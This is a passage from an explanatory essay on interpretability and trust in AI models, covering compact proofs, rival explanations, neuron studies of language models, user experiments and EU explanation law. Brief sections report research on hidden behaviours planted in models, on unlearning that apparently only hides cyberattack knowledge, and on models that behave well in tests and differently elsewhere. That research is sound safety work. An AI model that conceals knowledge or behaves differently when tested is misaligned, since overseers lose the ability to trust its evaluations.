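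Gross and colleagues therefore judge an explanation by two things, the length of the proof it permits and how close *b* comes to the true accuracy. They wrote 102 versions of the proof, which used the explanation to different degrees. Four of them show the pattern, with results averaged over the 151 networks:

| What the proof takes from the explanation | Approximate number of operations | Proved accuracy |
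|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it checks every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The network has three separate pathways, and the order of the four numbers hardly matters | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also, attention grows steadily with the size of the number | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also, simplified versions of two of the pathways can stand in for the real ones | 2 million | 61.0% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than checking every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. With even fewer operations, the guaranteed accuracy falls quickly, and for some of the cruder proofs it is practically zero. The networks were actually 99.92% accurate, so the whole shortfall comes from errors the proofs couldn't rule out. Gross and colleagues also compared proofs of the same length across networks. The guaranteed accuracy was higher for networks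 whose attention depended almost entirely on the size of the number, as described in the explanation. This suggests that the guaranteed accuracy measures how faithful an explanation is.

The main obstacle is that small errors in an explanation add up. Suppose a loan model works in 20 steps, the explanation for each step can be off by one point in either direction, and an applicant is ten points above the cut-off. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel out and typically total four or five points, so the applicant is almost certainly still above the cut-off. But someone writing a proof who doesn't know how the errors are related has to assume that all 20 point the same way. The total could then be 20 points, so they can't prove that the applicant would be approved. The same problem arose with the attention calculation, which multiplies several tables of numbers together. Gross and colleagues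 could approximate each table closely, but the worst case for the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out. If that's right, the problem will be worse in large networks, which have many more steps. One way around this would be to argue about typical cases instead of worst cases, but the result would no longer be a guarantee.

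*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of this kind, however it was found. The method matters for trust because it leads directly from an explanation to a contract, such as "right for at least 95% of inputs". But Gross and colleagues tried it only on toy networks with no neuron layer, and on a task where anyone can write down the right answer. No formula defines which applicants will repay, so the bank couldn't prove its model's accuracy this way. It might be able to prove something that doesn't depend on the future, for example that changing an applicant's recorded sex never changes the recommendation.

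### Several explanations for one network

Some networks use the Clock algorithm, some use the Pizza algorithm, and some contain both. Méloux and colleagues found that a single network can have conflicting explanations, often thousands, that all pass the usual tests.

One study used a network so small that a computer could check every possibility. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could do this in more than one way. It could compute whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, or it could compute whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is.

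Researchers usually look for explanations in one of two ways, and Méloux and colleagues tried both on a tiny network. One way is to find a circuit, a part of the network that does the task when everything else is deleted, and then work out what its neurons compute. They found 85 different circuits that did the task perfectly. Each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logical steps like "and" and "or", for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

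Other researchers begin with an algorithm and look for neurons that carry out its steps. To test a match, they overwrite those neurons and check whether the output changes as it should if the match is right. Méloux and colleagues tried just two algorithms, and both matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 places.

Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit method and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm method. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but the reduction stopped at about four functions. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the options to one either. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained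 3,209 circuits that worked.

A fair objection is that some of these explanations pass because the tests are too easy. A circuit that works when everything else is deleted can do the task by itself, but the full network may not rely only on that circuit. Méloux and colleagues accept that stricter rules might help, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. The objection is weaker against the algorithm method because that method intervenes on the network. Méloux and colleagues also concede that toy networks may be unusual, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why. Some of the rival explanations may also be versions of a single, more abstract account, as McCracken and colleagues argue for addition.

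When two explanations of a model pass every test, the effect on trust depends on what the model is being trusted to do. Suppose a bank's engineers find two such explanations of its loan model, and a loan officer wants to know whether the model ignores race. If race plays no part in either explanation, she has some reason to believe that it does, and she needn't choose between them. But if one includes a step that infers the applicant's race and the other doesn't, she can't trust the model to ignore race until someone finds an experiment that distinguishes the two. If the engineers had found only one of these explanations, they wouldn't have known that such an experiment was needed.

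Méloux and colleagues also describe a less strict view, that an explanation only has to help people predict or control the model. Physicists are used to this, since two formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. This standard is enough for many purposes, but adopting it means giving up the idea that people can trust a model because they have found out how it *really* decides.

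### Large language models in late 2026

Large language models are very far from these toys, but researchers' view of them changed a good deal during 2026.

For years the main obstacle was that single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in a well-known image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The leading theory, superposition, was that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so unrelated concepts share neurons. Researchers then trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the neurons' activity as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features are easier to interpret, but they come from a learned approximation of the original network's activity, which can differ from the original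 just as a surrogate model can.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reported that ordinary neurons describe a model's circuits as compactly as sparse autoencoders do. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made the claim that got the most attention that October. He had helped to find some of the original evidence for superposition, but in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* he argues that he and others misread it. In his view, many neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs began with one and expanded from it. For example, a neuron that detected the letter pair "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair.

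Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately and calls each a pole. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model, about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. The new figures are much better, but they depend on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it and on what counts as one job. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and advises against putting too much confidence in the number.

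In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the Gospel of John and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a single fact usually depends on many neurons, but most of these represent something related to the fact, so researchers can still read the fact from them.

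These results concern whether each part makes sense. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring how much of the model's work the descriptions capture. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each piece of text to a few specialised sub-networks called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations at each step, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%, so researchers can concentrate on the remaining activations.

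Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. To test each description, they had a second model read only that description and guess how active the neuron would be on each word. They switched the neuron off, which made the model worse, and then replaced its activity with the guesses. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

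That is a remarkable result for a one- or two-sentence description, but it still leaves 27% unrecovered. It also covers only one neuron at a time, and only its strong activations, which are the easiest to describe. Nobody has yet replaced all of a large model's neurons with their descriptions and checked whether the model still works. The experience of Gross and colleagues suggests this would be much harder, because the errors of many thousands of neurons could compound. These figures therefore don't mean that researchers can explain 90%, or even 73%, of what a language model does.

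The number of parts is also a problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs to keep its loss from rising more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for a single token (a word or part of a word) falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has far more neurons. Reading a description of each of those 286,000 neurons, at one a second, would take more than three days. A person would need a summary, which raises the familiar problem of what the summary leaves out.

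Neurons are also only one part of a model. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that he expects researchers to need separate methods for attention and for the channel that carries information between layers. The companies with the most capable models also keep their designs private. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that outsiders don't know whether the neuron results hold for those models, though at least some of the work probably applies to them.

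### Complete understanding or useful parts

A laboratory about to release a model may only need to know whether it has some hidden behaviour or whether a safety measure worked, not how everything in it works. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried neurons on tasks like these, using models with public weights. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods for changing a model's behaviour. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that further training had hidden in a model.

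"Unlearning" is supposed to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, in this case about cyberattacks. Shone and Dunlap's most useful finding is that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead. A model answers fewer test questions correctly after unlearning, so a laboratory that relied only on the test would have had false confidence in the safety measure. Discovering this took far less than a complete explanation of the model.

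This is a good argument for what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls pragmatic interpretability, which aims at particular safety tasks. People can judge such work by whether it succeeds at its task, such as whether an auditor finds the planted behaviour. If a simpler method finds it more often, the laboratory can use that instead. Pragmatic work also doesn't have to wait for a complete account of a model, which the company may have replaced by the time anyone finishes the account.

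Barez and colleagues contrast it with ambitious interpretability, which aims at complete understanding. The argument for this approach is that partial knowledge can reveal a problem but can't show that there are no others. If an engineer finds a group of neurons that detects applicants' race and makes the model more likely to refuse them, she has shown that the model discriminates. To show that it doesn't, she would have to rule out every other route to the same result, including routes through neurons that nobody understands. If those make up 3% of a million neurons, she has 30,000 left to check. Barez and colleagues worry about models that behave well in tests and differently elsewhere, and they list false confidence from partial understanding among the field's risks.

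No one yet knows whether a network can be completely understood. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls the hopeful view the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn and that generalise to new cases. The small adding network supports this, and so does the trend in research on neurons. But the principle doesn't cover a network's memorised examples and leftover noise, which can affect its outputs without following any rule that a person could learn. A complete explanation would have to include these too, and there may be no description of them shorter than the weights themselves.

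## What people do when they are shown how a model works

Nobody has a complete explanation of a large network that a person could read, but when a model is just a short formula, the formula explains it completely. Researchers can show people such a formula and see whether they still follow the model's mistakes. If they do, complete explanations of larger models won't be enough to justify trusting those models' decisions.

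Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments of this kind with 3,800 people (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). They registered their hypotheses before each experiment, so they couldn't later present unexpected results as predictions.

### Pricing apartments with the formula in view

The participants, crowd workers in the United States, estimated what apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side had sold for. Most had help from a model that multiplied the number of bathrooms by $350,000, added $1,000 for each square foot and subtracted $260,000. This gives $840,000 for a one-bathroom apartment of 750 square feet, and one such apartment had sold for $849,000. The model was often further off, but it accounted for 82% of the variation in prices.

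The first experiment randomly divided 1,250 people into five groups. Two groups saw a model's whole formula, two saw only a model's predictions, and the fifth had no model. Within each pair, one group's model was the formula above and the other's had six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. The extra features hardly changed the predictions, which the researchers rounded to the nearest $100,000. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, so differences between the four model groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

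Participants practised on ten apartments and learned their real prices. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price.

As the researchers had expected, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's output. People who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst, behind even those who had seen only the model's predictions. The eight-feature formula was a complete explanation, enough to calculate the prediction exactly, but it had more terms than most of them could use.

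The experiment also tested whether people followed the model when that would help them. On the ten ordinary apartments, people with a model predicted prices more accurately than people without one, but the model alone was more accurate than either group, so on average people would have done better to copy it. Those who saw the short formula stayed no closer to their model's predictions than those who had the eight-feature black box. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so it could have missed a smaller one. If anything, seeing a formula moved people's predictions slightly further from the model's on these apartments. People with the short formula still said they were more confident in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but that difference did not reappear in the second experiment.

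The researchers included the last two apartments because the formula would price them far too high. Each had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other had three, and the formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. The three-bathroom apartment had 726 square feet, and it had no real price because the researchers had invented it. The formula gives about $1.5 million for it, $700,000 more than for the same apartment with one bathroom. The two-bathroom apartment was real and had sold for $649,000, but the short formula gives $1,190,000 for it.

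Every group with a model priced both apartments higher than the group without one. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who couldn't, even though the formula showed the weight that caused the mistake. A difference that large would occur by chance only about three times in a thousand. On the two-bathroom apartment, seeing the formula made no reliable difference to how far people moved from the prediction, though the researchers report that those who saw it ended up further from the real price.

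The three later experiments checked whether this result would hold up and tried to find its cause.

| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the three-bathroom price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices one tenth as high, close to the American median | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every apartment before they met the model | No difference |
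| 4, without a warning | 397 | People did not guess the model's output first | Worse |
| 4, with a warning | 403 | A red message pointed out the odd mix of bedrooms and bathrooms | No difference |

The third experiment also used another measure of how closely people followed the predictions, called weight of advice. It is the distance a person moves towards a piece of advice, divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Showing people the short formula instead of the eight-feature black box did not raise this figure either, and neither did telling them that the predictions came from a human expert.

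### Why people missed the mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights and sums in the formula overloaded people, so they paid less attention to the apartment and failed to notice that it had three bathrooms and one bedroom. The third and fourth experiments fit this account. The harm from seeing the formula disappeared when people had already priced the apartment themselves, and so must have looked at it, and when a red message showed them what they might have overlooked.

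But the fourth experiment used only the short formula, which contains three numbers, and it's hard to believe that three numbers would overload anyone. If the amount of information were the cause, people shown the eight-feature formula in the first experiment should also have been clearly worse at correcting the mistake than people shown the short one, and they weren't.

The researchers considered a second cause, anchoring, in which people's estimates are pulled towards a number they can see. In the first two experiments, people gave their final price with their own guess of the model's output still on the screen. Those who knew the formula had correctly guessed a high output, which may have pulled their final price up. But anchoring can't be the whole cause, because people who saw the formula still did worse in the fourth experiment, which left out the guess.

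People who are shown a model's formula may also adopt its method, and a pilot study for the third experiment supports this. Participants priced each apartment before seeing the model's prediction for it, but after seeing its predictions for earlier apartments. Those with the short formula gave first estimates that were closer to the predictions they had not yet seen, apparently because they had started to value apartments the way the model does, at $350,000 a bathroom. This helps when the model is right, but when it is wrong, people who have learned its method will make the same mistake and find its prediction reasonable.

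This account fits the other results about as well as overload does. In the third experiment, people priced everything before they saw the model, so it couldn't influence their first estimates. The red message in the fourth pointed out the odd combination and also asked people to consider it, so it could have helped people who had noticed the three bathrooms and seen no reason to object. A simple test would be to ask people afterwards how many bathrooms the apartment had, since overload is the wrong explanation if most of them knew.

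The difference between the two accounts matters less for the loan officer, because on either one she should form her own view of an application before she sees the model or its recommendation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest testing this precaution, along with a second program that flags unusual cases and a display that hides the model's workings until someone asks for them.

These experiments also offer some support to defenders of explanation. To design the traps, the researchers read the formula, noticed that it overvalued bathrooms, and worked out which apartments it would badly misprice. They say this would have been harder with a black box. The explanation therefore helped the researchers, acting as auditors, to find the flaw, but it made ordinary users less likely to correct it. The researchers were looking for a flaw and could take as long as necessary, while the users priced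 a dozen apartments for a flat fee of $2.50 or less, with no bonus for accuracy.

Other reasons for caution are that all four experiments used one task and one kind of model, and that the participants were not professionals. Some participants may have doubted the short formula because it ignored six of the eight facts they could see. An experienced loan officer might notice an odd application whatever else was on the screen. But the bank would have to test that, since the researchers wrongly expected people to follow a clear and simple model more closely.

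### Understanding a model and feeling that one does

A better explanation might still improve people's understanding, which might then lead them to the right amount of trust. *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested both steps. Its 199 participants learned about a university admissions algorithm through interfaces that differed in two ways: whether they showed the algorithm's inner workings, and whether people could change an applicant's details and see what happened to the decision.

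People understood the algorithm better when they were shown its workings or could interact with it. Interaction helped more but took longer. Their trust did not depend on which interface they had used or how well they understood the algorithm.

This result is a problem for the trust argument, which depends on understanding either raising or lowering trust. The experiment used only one algorithm, so it can't show whether participants trusted it too much or too little. But if people who understand an algorithm trust it just as much as people who don't, their trust must come mainly from something else. Understanding may still have affected individual participants' trust, because admissions decisions involve values. Two people may both see exactly how much an algorithm counts test scores, and one may approve while the other objects, which would leave the average unchanged.

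People may also believe they understand a model when they don't. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Most people think they know how a zip works until someone asks them to explain it. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the same illusion in people without technical training who were using SHAP, a method that gives each feature a share of the credit for an output. They ran moderated sessions with 40 people and an online study with 107 more. Participants saw explanations of single predictions and had to work out how the model behaved in general. They rated their own understanding lower after the researchers examined it.

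The result shows that a person's report of understanding a model is weak evidence that they do. A bank that wants to know whether its officers understand the loan model should give them new applications and ask them to predict what the model will recommend. Because these explanations were local, the result doesn't show that people would overrate their understanding of a global one.

Professional training doesn't remove the problem. For *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed 197. The data scientists had to use two tools to find common problems with data and models. One was SHAP, and the other displayed a generalised additive model, a readable kind of model that gives each feature its own score and adds the scores up. The second tool plots each feature's score as a curve, so in the basic version of such a model the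 curves show the whole model. Many data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed.

The data scientists in this study were the kind of people a bank would ask to check a model before its officers saw it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found their formula's flaw by reading it, but they had built the model and knew what kind of flaw they were looking for. The data scientists were in a more realistic position, and a readable display wasn't enough for many of them.

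### Whether trust follows the model's quality

Many studies since then have asked whether explanations raise trust. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies by Atf and Lewis, pooled the most direct evidence and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. People tend to report more trust in systems that are better explained, though other factors matter too.

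A correlation of this kind can't show whether the trust is warranted. If explanations raised trust in good and bad models equally, every increase would still count as a success in a meta-analysis. To find out whether people trust better models more, researchers have to give them models that differ in quality. Otherwise they may only be measuring how reassuring the explanation is, as happened with the law students whose trust in a biased bail model depended on which features its explanation mentioned.

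Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, compared models of different quality. They asked 196 people to imagine running a company and choosing a system to recognise handwritten digits. For the first choice, participants saw only accuracy figures. One model scored 99% on one set of images but 80% on a separate validation set, while the other scored 95% and 90%. A large gap between the two figures suggests that a model has memorised examples instead of learning something general. The researchers explained the two measures, and participants correctly rated the second model as more trustworthy. On a six-point scale where lower numbers mean more trust, it averaged 2.37, compared with 2.95 for the first.

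About half of the participants then compared two more models using a global picture and some local examples. The global picture was a map with a point for every image in the dataset, coloured by whether the method counted the model as certain or uncertain about it. The local examples were a few of the images themselves, shown beside the map. The two models had identical accuracy figures, but one had far fewer uncertain points, and its uncertain images were badly written digits that a person might also struggle to read. Participants trusted this model more, by 2.91 to 3.51.

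People did trust the better model more in this experiment, which is encouraging, but the two models differed in two ways at once. Of the 85 people who explained their choice, 36 looked at how many points were uncertain and 29 looked at whether the labels on single images made sense. Judging a model by its number of uncertain points is risky, because an overconfident model would also have few. The experiment didn't include an overconfident model, so we can't tell whether the map would have led people who counted uncertain points to trust one.

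On the questionnaires that both groups filled in, people who saw the picture were also no more satisfied with their explanation than people who saw only accuracy figures, and they trusted it no more. Newen and colleagues describe a difference in mistrust as significant, but its p-value of 0.070 is above the 0.05 threshold they had set. The study measured trust but not reliance, because all of these results are ratings and nobody had to act on a model's output and face the consequences.

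*It seems smart but it acts stupid* varied both the model's accuracy and its explanations. Participants estimated the jail time in 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI. They trusted the accurate model more, and their stated trust in it grew as they went through the cases. Explanations that resembled a human's reasons had no general effect on trust, but they raised it when the model was accurate. This pattern fits the trust argument, but it isn't clear that the explanations showed people which model was better. People could judge the advice over 20 cases, and they may have welcomed a human-sounding reason only from a model they already thought was good.

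A newer study of courts uses the more common design. According to a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with help from AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

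Both explanations raised trust. The study measured cognitive trust, which concerns how competent and reliable something seems, and affective trust, which is more emotional. On a seven-point scale, cognitive trust rose from 2.82 to 4.22 and affective trust from 2.72 to 3.60. These large increases only brought trust to around the middle of the scale. People's intention to appeal also fell, from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 with an explanation of the process and 4.33 with an explanation of the outcome.

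Trust was higher with an explanation than without one, but the reported results don't separate good recommendations from bad. The effect on appeals is more worrying, because appeals are one way courts discover their mistakes. If an explanation makes people less likely to appeal whether or not the AI was right, more wrong rulings will stand.

Respect is another good reason to give these explanations. A person who loses in court may deserve one even if they learn nothing from it about how accurate the AI is. The researchers found that feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanation and trust. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, also found that people see AI judges as less fair than human ones, and that the gap narrows when the AI's decisions are easier to interpret or when the parties get a hearing. But they found that people's preference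 for human judges seemed to depend more on how accurate and thorough they expected the judge to be. An explanation that only conveys respect gives people no evidence of accuracy or thoroughness.

Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022) varied how much information people received about an automated loan-approval system. The amount affected whether people considered the explanation adequate, and those who did tended to rate the system as more trustworthy. A bank could therefore get higher trust ratings by explaining more, without improving its model.

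### What European law counts as an explanation

Judges have also had to decide whether a complete explanation is a useful one. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes a case in which an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known in the court papers as CK, a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK wanted to know how the firm had reached its assessment. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people in this position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court found that the firm hadn't provided this information, and the dispute over what the firm had to tell CK went to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

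The Court ruled on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, that the firm must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used and how. Neither the algorithm itself nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation is concise and intelligible enough to meet this standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. A firm that says the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court handling the case, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

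The Court treated completeness and intelligibility as separate and required intelligibility. The apartment experiments support that choice, since people shown a full formula with only eight features predicted its output worse than people shown none of it. The Court suggested something closer to a local explanation. For example, a refused applicant might learn that the model would have approved her with one late payment instead of two. She could then check whether the bank had counted her late payments correctly, and complain if it hadn't.

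Explanations can also help people contest decisions, which is a different purpose from trust. *Comparing the right to an explanation of judicial AI by function* (Metikoš, Iglesias Keller and colleagues, 2026) compares the law in the EU, Brazil and China, and describes the right as a proposed remedy for systems so opaque that people in court can't contest their outputs. An explanation that serves this purpose should make a person with a good case more likely to challenge a decision. The Dublin study found that explanations made people less likely to appeal, and courts would need to know whether the people who were discouraged had weak cases.

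Critics still doubt that the ruling will help much. Three researchers in Germany argued in 2026 that people can't use the most popular explanation methods to find out whether a decision about them was wrong, according to SmarterArticles. A loan applicant may learn exactly how much her late payments counted and still not know whether she would have repaid the loan.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also contains a right to explanation. It applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on someone, and that person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. These systems include ones that assess creditworthiness and ones that help courts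 apply the law. The right also covers decisions that a person makes using a model's output, as the loan officer does, but it doesn't require the bank to explain the whole model.

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, along with most of the rules for high-risk systems. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Those for the listed uses, including credit scoring, now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products begin on 2 August 2028. Because Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, a lawyer could argue that it has applied since August 2026. But the right depends on a system counting as high-risk, so applicants may find it hard to use before the rules for such systems take effect. Until then, the privacy law and the Court's reading of it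 are a stronger basis for a request.

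## When knowing how a model works warrants trust in it

People can misuse good evidence, so the apartment and bail experiments don't settle whether an explanation gives them good evidence. Even if the loan officer understood the bank's model completely and reasoned about it without mistakes, it wouldn't be obvious that she should trust it.

### Two conditions

Jacovi and Miller set two conditions for trust based on seeing how a model works. The person must understand the model's actual reasoning, and that reasoning must match what she already has grounds to consider good reasoning for the task. Her beliefs count only if they are relevant to the contract. A loan officer who thinks women are bad with money might like a model that scores women lower, but her prejudice doesn't help predict who will repay.

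Intrinsic trust comes from knowing how a model works, much as a patient might trust a doctor who backs up a diagnosis with respected studies. Extrinsic trust comes from behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. For a model, that record is its results in tests and in use, and the trust is only as reliable as the testing.

The two conditions can fail separately. The law students who trusted a biased bail model had seen a surrogate that left out race and gender. They had good reason to approve of the surrogate's reasoning, but it differed from the model's.

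A layperson can understand a small decision tree perfectly and still not be warranted in trusting it. For example, a tree might send pneumonia patients to hospital if the level of urea nitrogen in their blood is high. Anyone can follow this rule and predict the tree's output for every patient. If someone reversed the rule, so that patients with low levels went to hospital, a doctor would object, because high levels can be a sign of kidney damage or internal bleeding. A layperson would find both trees equally easy to read and equally plausible. Her trust in the original tree is unwarranted because she would trust the reversed one just as much.

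She could ask a doctor to read the tree. Jacovi and Miller count this as extrinsic trust, because she is relying on the doctor's opinion, and whether the doctor deserves her trust is a question about people rather than AI. This makes the trust argument a little easier to defend, because an explanation might support trust among many people who can't assess it if someone competent and honest has assessed it.

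The person also doesn't always need a complete explanation. She might think that the number of commas in a text should never affect a decision about it. Even a very rough account of the model is enough to check this if it covers commas, but an accurate and readable account that omits them doesn't help. However, someone can only tell her that commas never matter after checking every way they could, so even a short answer may depend on a thorough investigation.

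For large models, the first condition is the harder one to meet. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* that nobody could understand a full specification of such a model, and that any explanation people can understand is only approximately correct.

### A model that is right half the time

Jacovi and Miller use a model no more accurate than a coin flip to show what an explanation can add. Suppose a loan model assesses 50 salaried applicants and 50 self-employed ones. It is right about 45 of the salaried applicants and 5 of the self-employed, so its accuracy is 50%. A loan officer who knows only this figure can't do better than chance by following the model or by reversing its decisions. If she also knows how the errors divide between the groups, she can follow the model for salaried applicants and reverse its decisions for the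 self-employed.

| What the officer does | Right, salaried | Right, self-employed | Total right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every recommendation | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Reverses every recommendation | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Follows for salaried, reverses for self-employed | 45 | 45 | 90 |

The model is the same in every row. It can't meet the contract "right for nine in ten applicants", but it can meet "right for nine in ten salaried applicants", and the officer now has a reason to trust that it will. Jacovi and Miller conclude that trusting a model to be correct means having access to the patterns that separate its right outputs from its wrong ones, rather than trusting its overall performance.

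But an account of how the model works may not include those patterns. The officer might learn that the model treats irregular income as a strong sign of default. To conclude that it is wrong about self-employed people, she also has to know that many of them repay despite irregular incomes. If the bank has kept records of who repaid, it could find the pattern by counting errors in each group, without explaining the model. Jacovi and Miller mention in a footnote that accurate probabilities attached to the model's outputs could have a similar effect.

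The example therefore shows the value of knowing where a model fails. An explanation is one of several ways to find out, and its advantage is that it can reveal a group nobody had thought to count.

### Measuring whether trust is warranted

Asking people how much they trust a model can't show whether their trust is warranted. Jacovi and Miller add that their answers may not measure trust, because trust requires risk and many experiments use trivial tasks. They looked at seven datasets commonly used to study explanations of language models. Only two or three involved both a task that takes people real effort and a mistake that would matter.

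They propose a causal test:

1. Measure how much people trust the model.
2. Change the model's real quality, for instance by damaging it, improving it or replacing it with one that is always right.
3. Measure their trust again.

The more people's trust in a model changes when its quality changes, the more of that trust is warranted. Suppose a bank's officers rate their trust in its loan model at 5 out of 7. The bank then replaces the model with one that is right for 70% of applicants instead of 90%, but keeps the same screens and style of explanation. If the officers' rating drops to 3, at least some of their trust depended on the model's quality, but if it stays at 5, none of it did.

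The officers' trust might drop because they noticed some strange recommendations, rather than because of the explanations. To find out, the bank would need to check whether trust falls less in a second group of officers who use the same two models without explanations. The result also applies only to the kind of damage the bank chose. Officers who notice frequent random errors might not notice a model that penalises a single postcode. As Ferrario and Loi's point about causal links implies, officers' trust can also respond to a model's quality and still be too high for both models.

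Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment did the reverse of this test, keeping the model the same and changing only the explanation. A bank should run both versions, because officers' trust might fall when the model gets worse but also rise when someone makes the explanation more flattering, and the causal test alone would miss the second effect.

*X-ToM* (Akula, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses two measures of whether people know which cases a model gets right. Justified positive trust is the share of the model's right outputs that a person expects to be right, and justified negative trust is the share of its wrong outputs that the person expects to be wrong.

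The loan model gets 900 of 1,000 applicants right. Suppose the officer expects it to be right about 810 of those 900 and wrong about 60 of the other 100, so she scores 90% on the right outputs and 60% on the wrong ones. A colleague who thinks the model is always right scores 100% and 0%. The two scores need to be read together, because people can raise one by lowering the other. Someone who guesses at random, expecting a right output a fraction *p* of the time, will score about *p* on the first and 1 − *p* on the second, which add up to 100%. The officer's scores add up to 150%, so she knows something about where the model fails. The overall share of correct expectations doesn't show this, since it is 87% for her and 90% for her colleague. Akula and colleagues also report a combined score of roughly this kind, but the two separate scores are more informative.

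One study tested 120 people with no background in computer vision on a system that finds body parts and poses in photographs. One group saw only the system's answers, and a second also saw saliency maps that highlighted parts of each photograph. The third group used X-ToM, a program that explains the system through a dialogue. Each person in this group looked at a blurred photograph and tried to work out, for example, whether someone was walking or running. They asked about parts of the body, and the program revealed small areas of the picture, chosen according to its estimate of what the person already knew. Afterwards, all three groups looked at new photographs and answered questions such as "In which of these four pictures would the system find the left arm?"

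The X-ToM group scored higher on both kinds of justified trust, while people who saw saliency maps scored no higher than those who saw no explanation. The groups didn't differ significantly in how understandable they rated what they saw, so a survey about understanding would not have shown the improvement.

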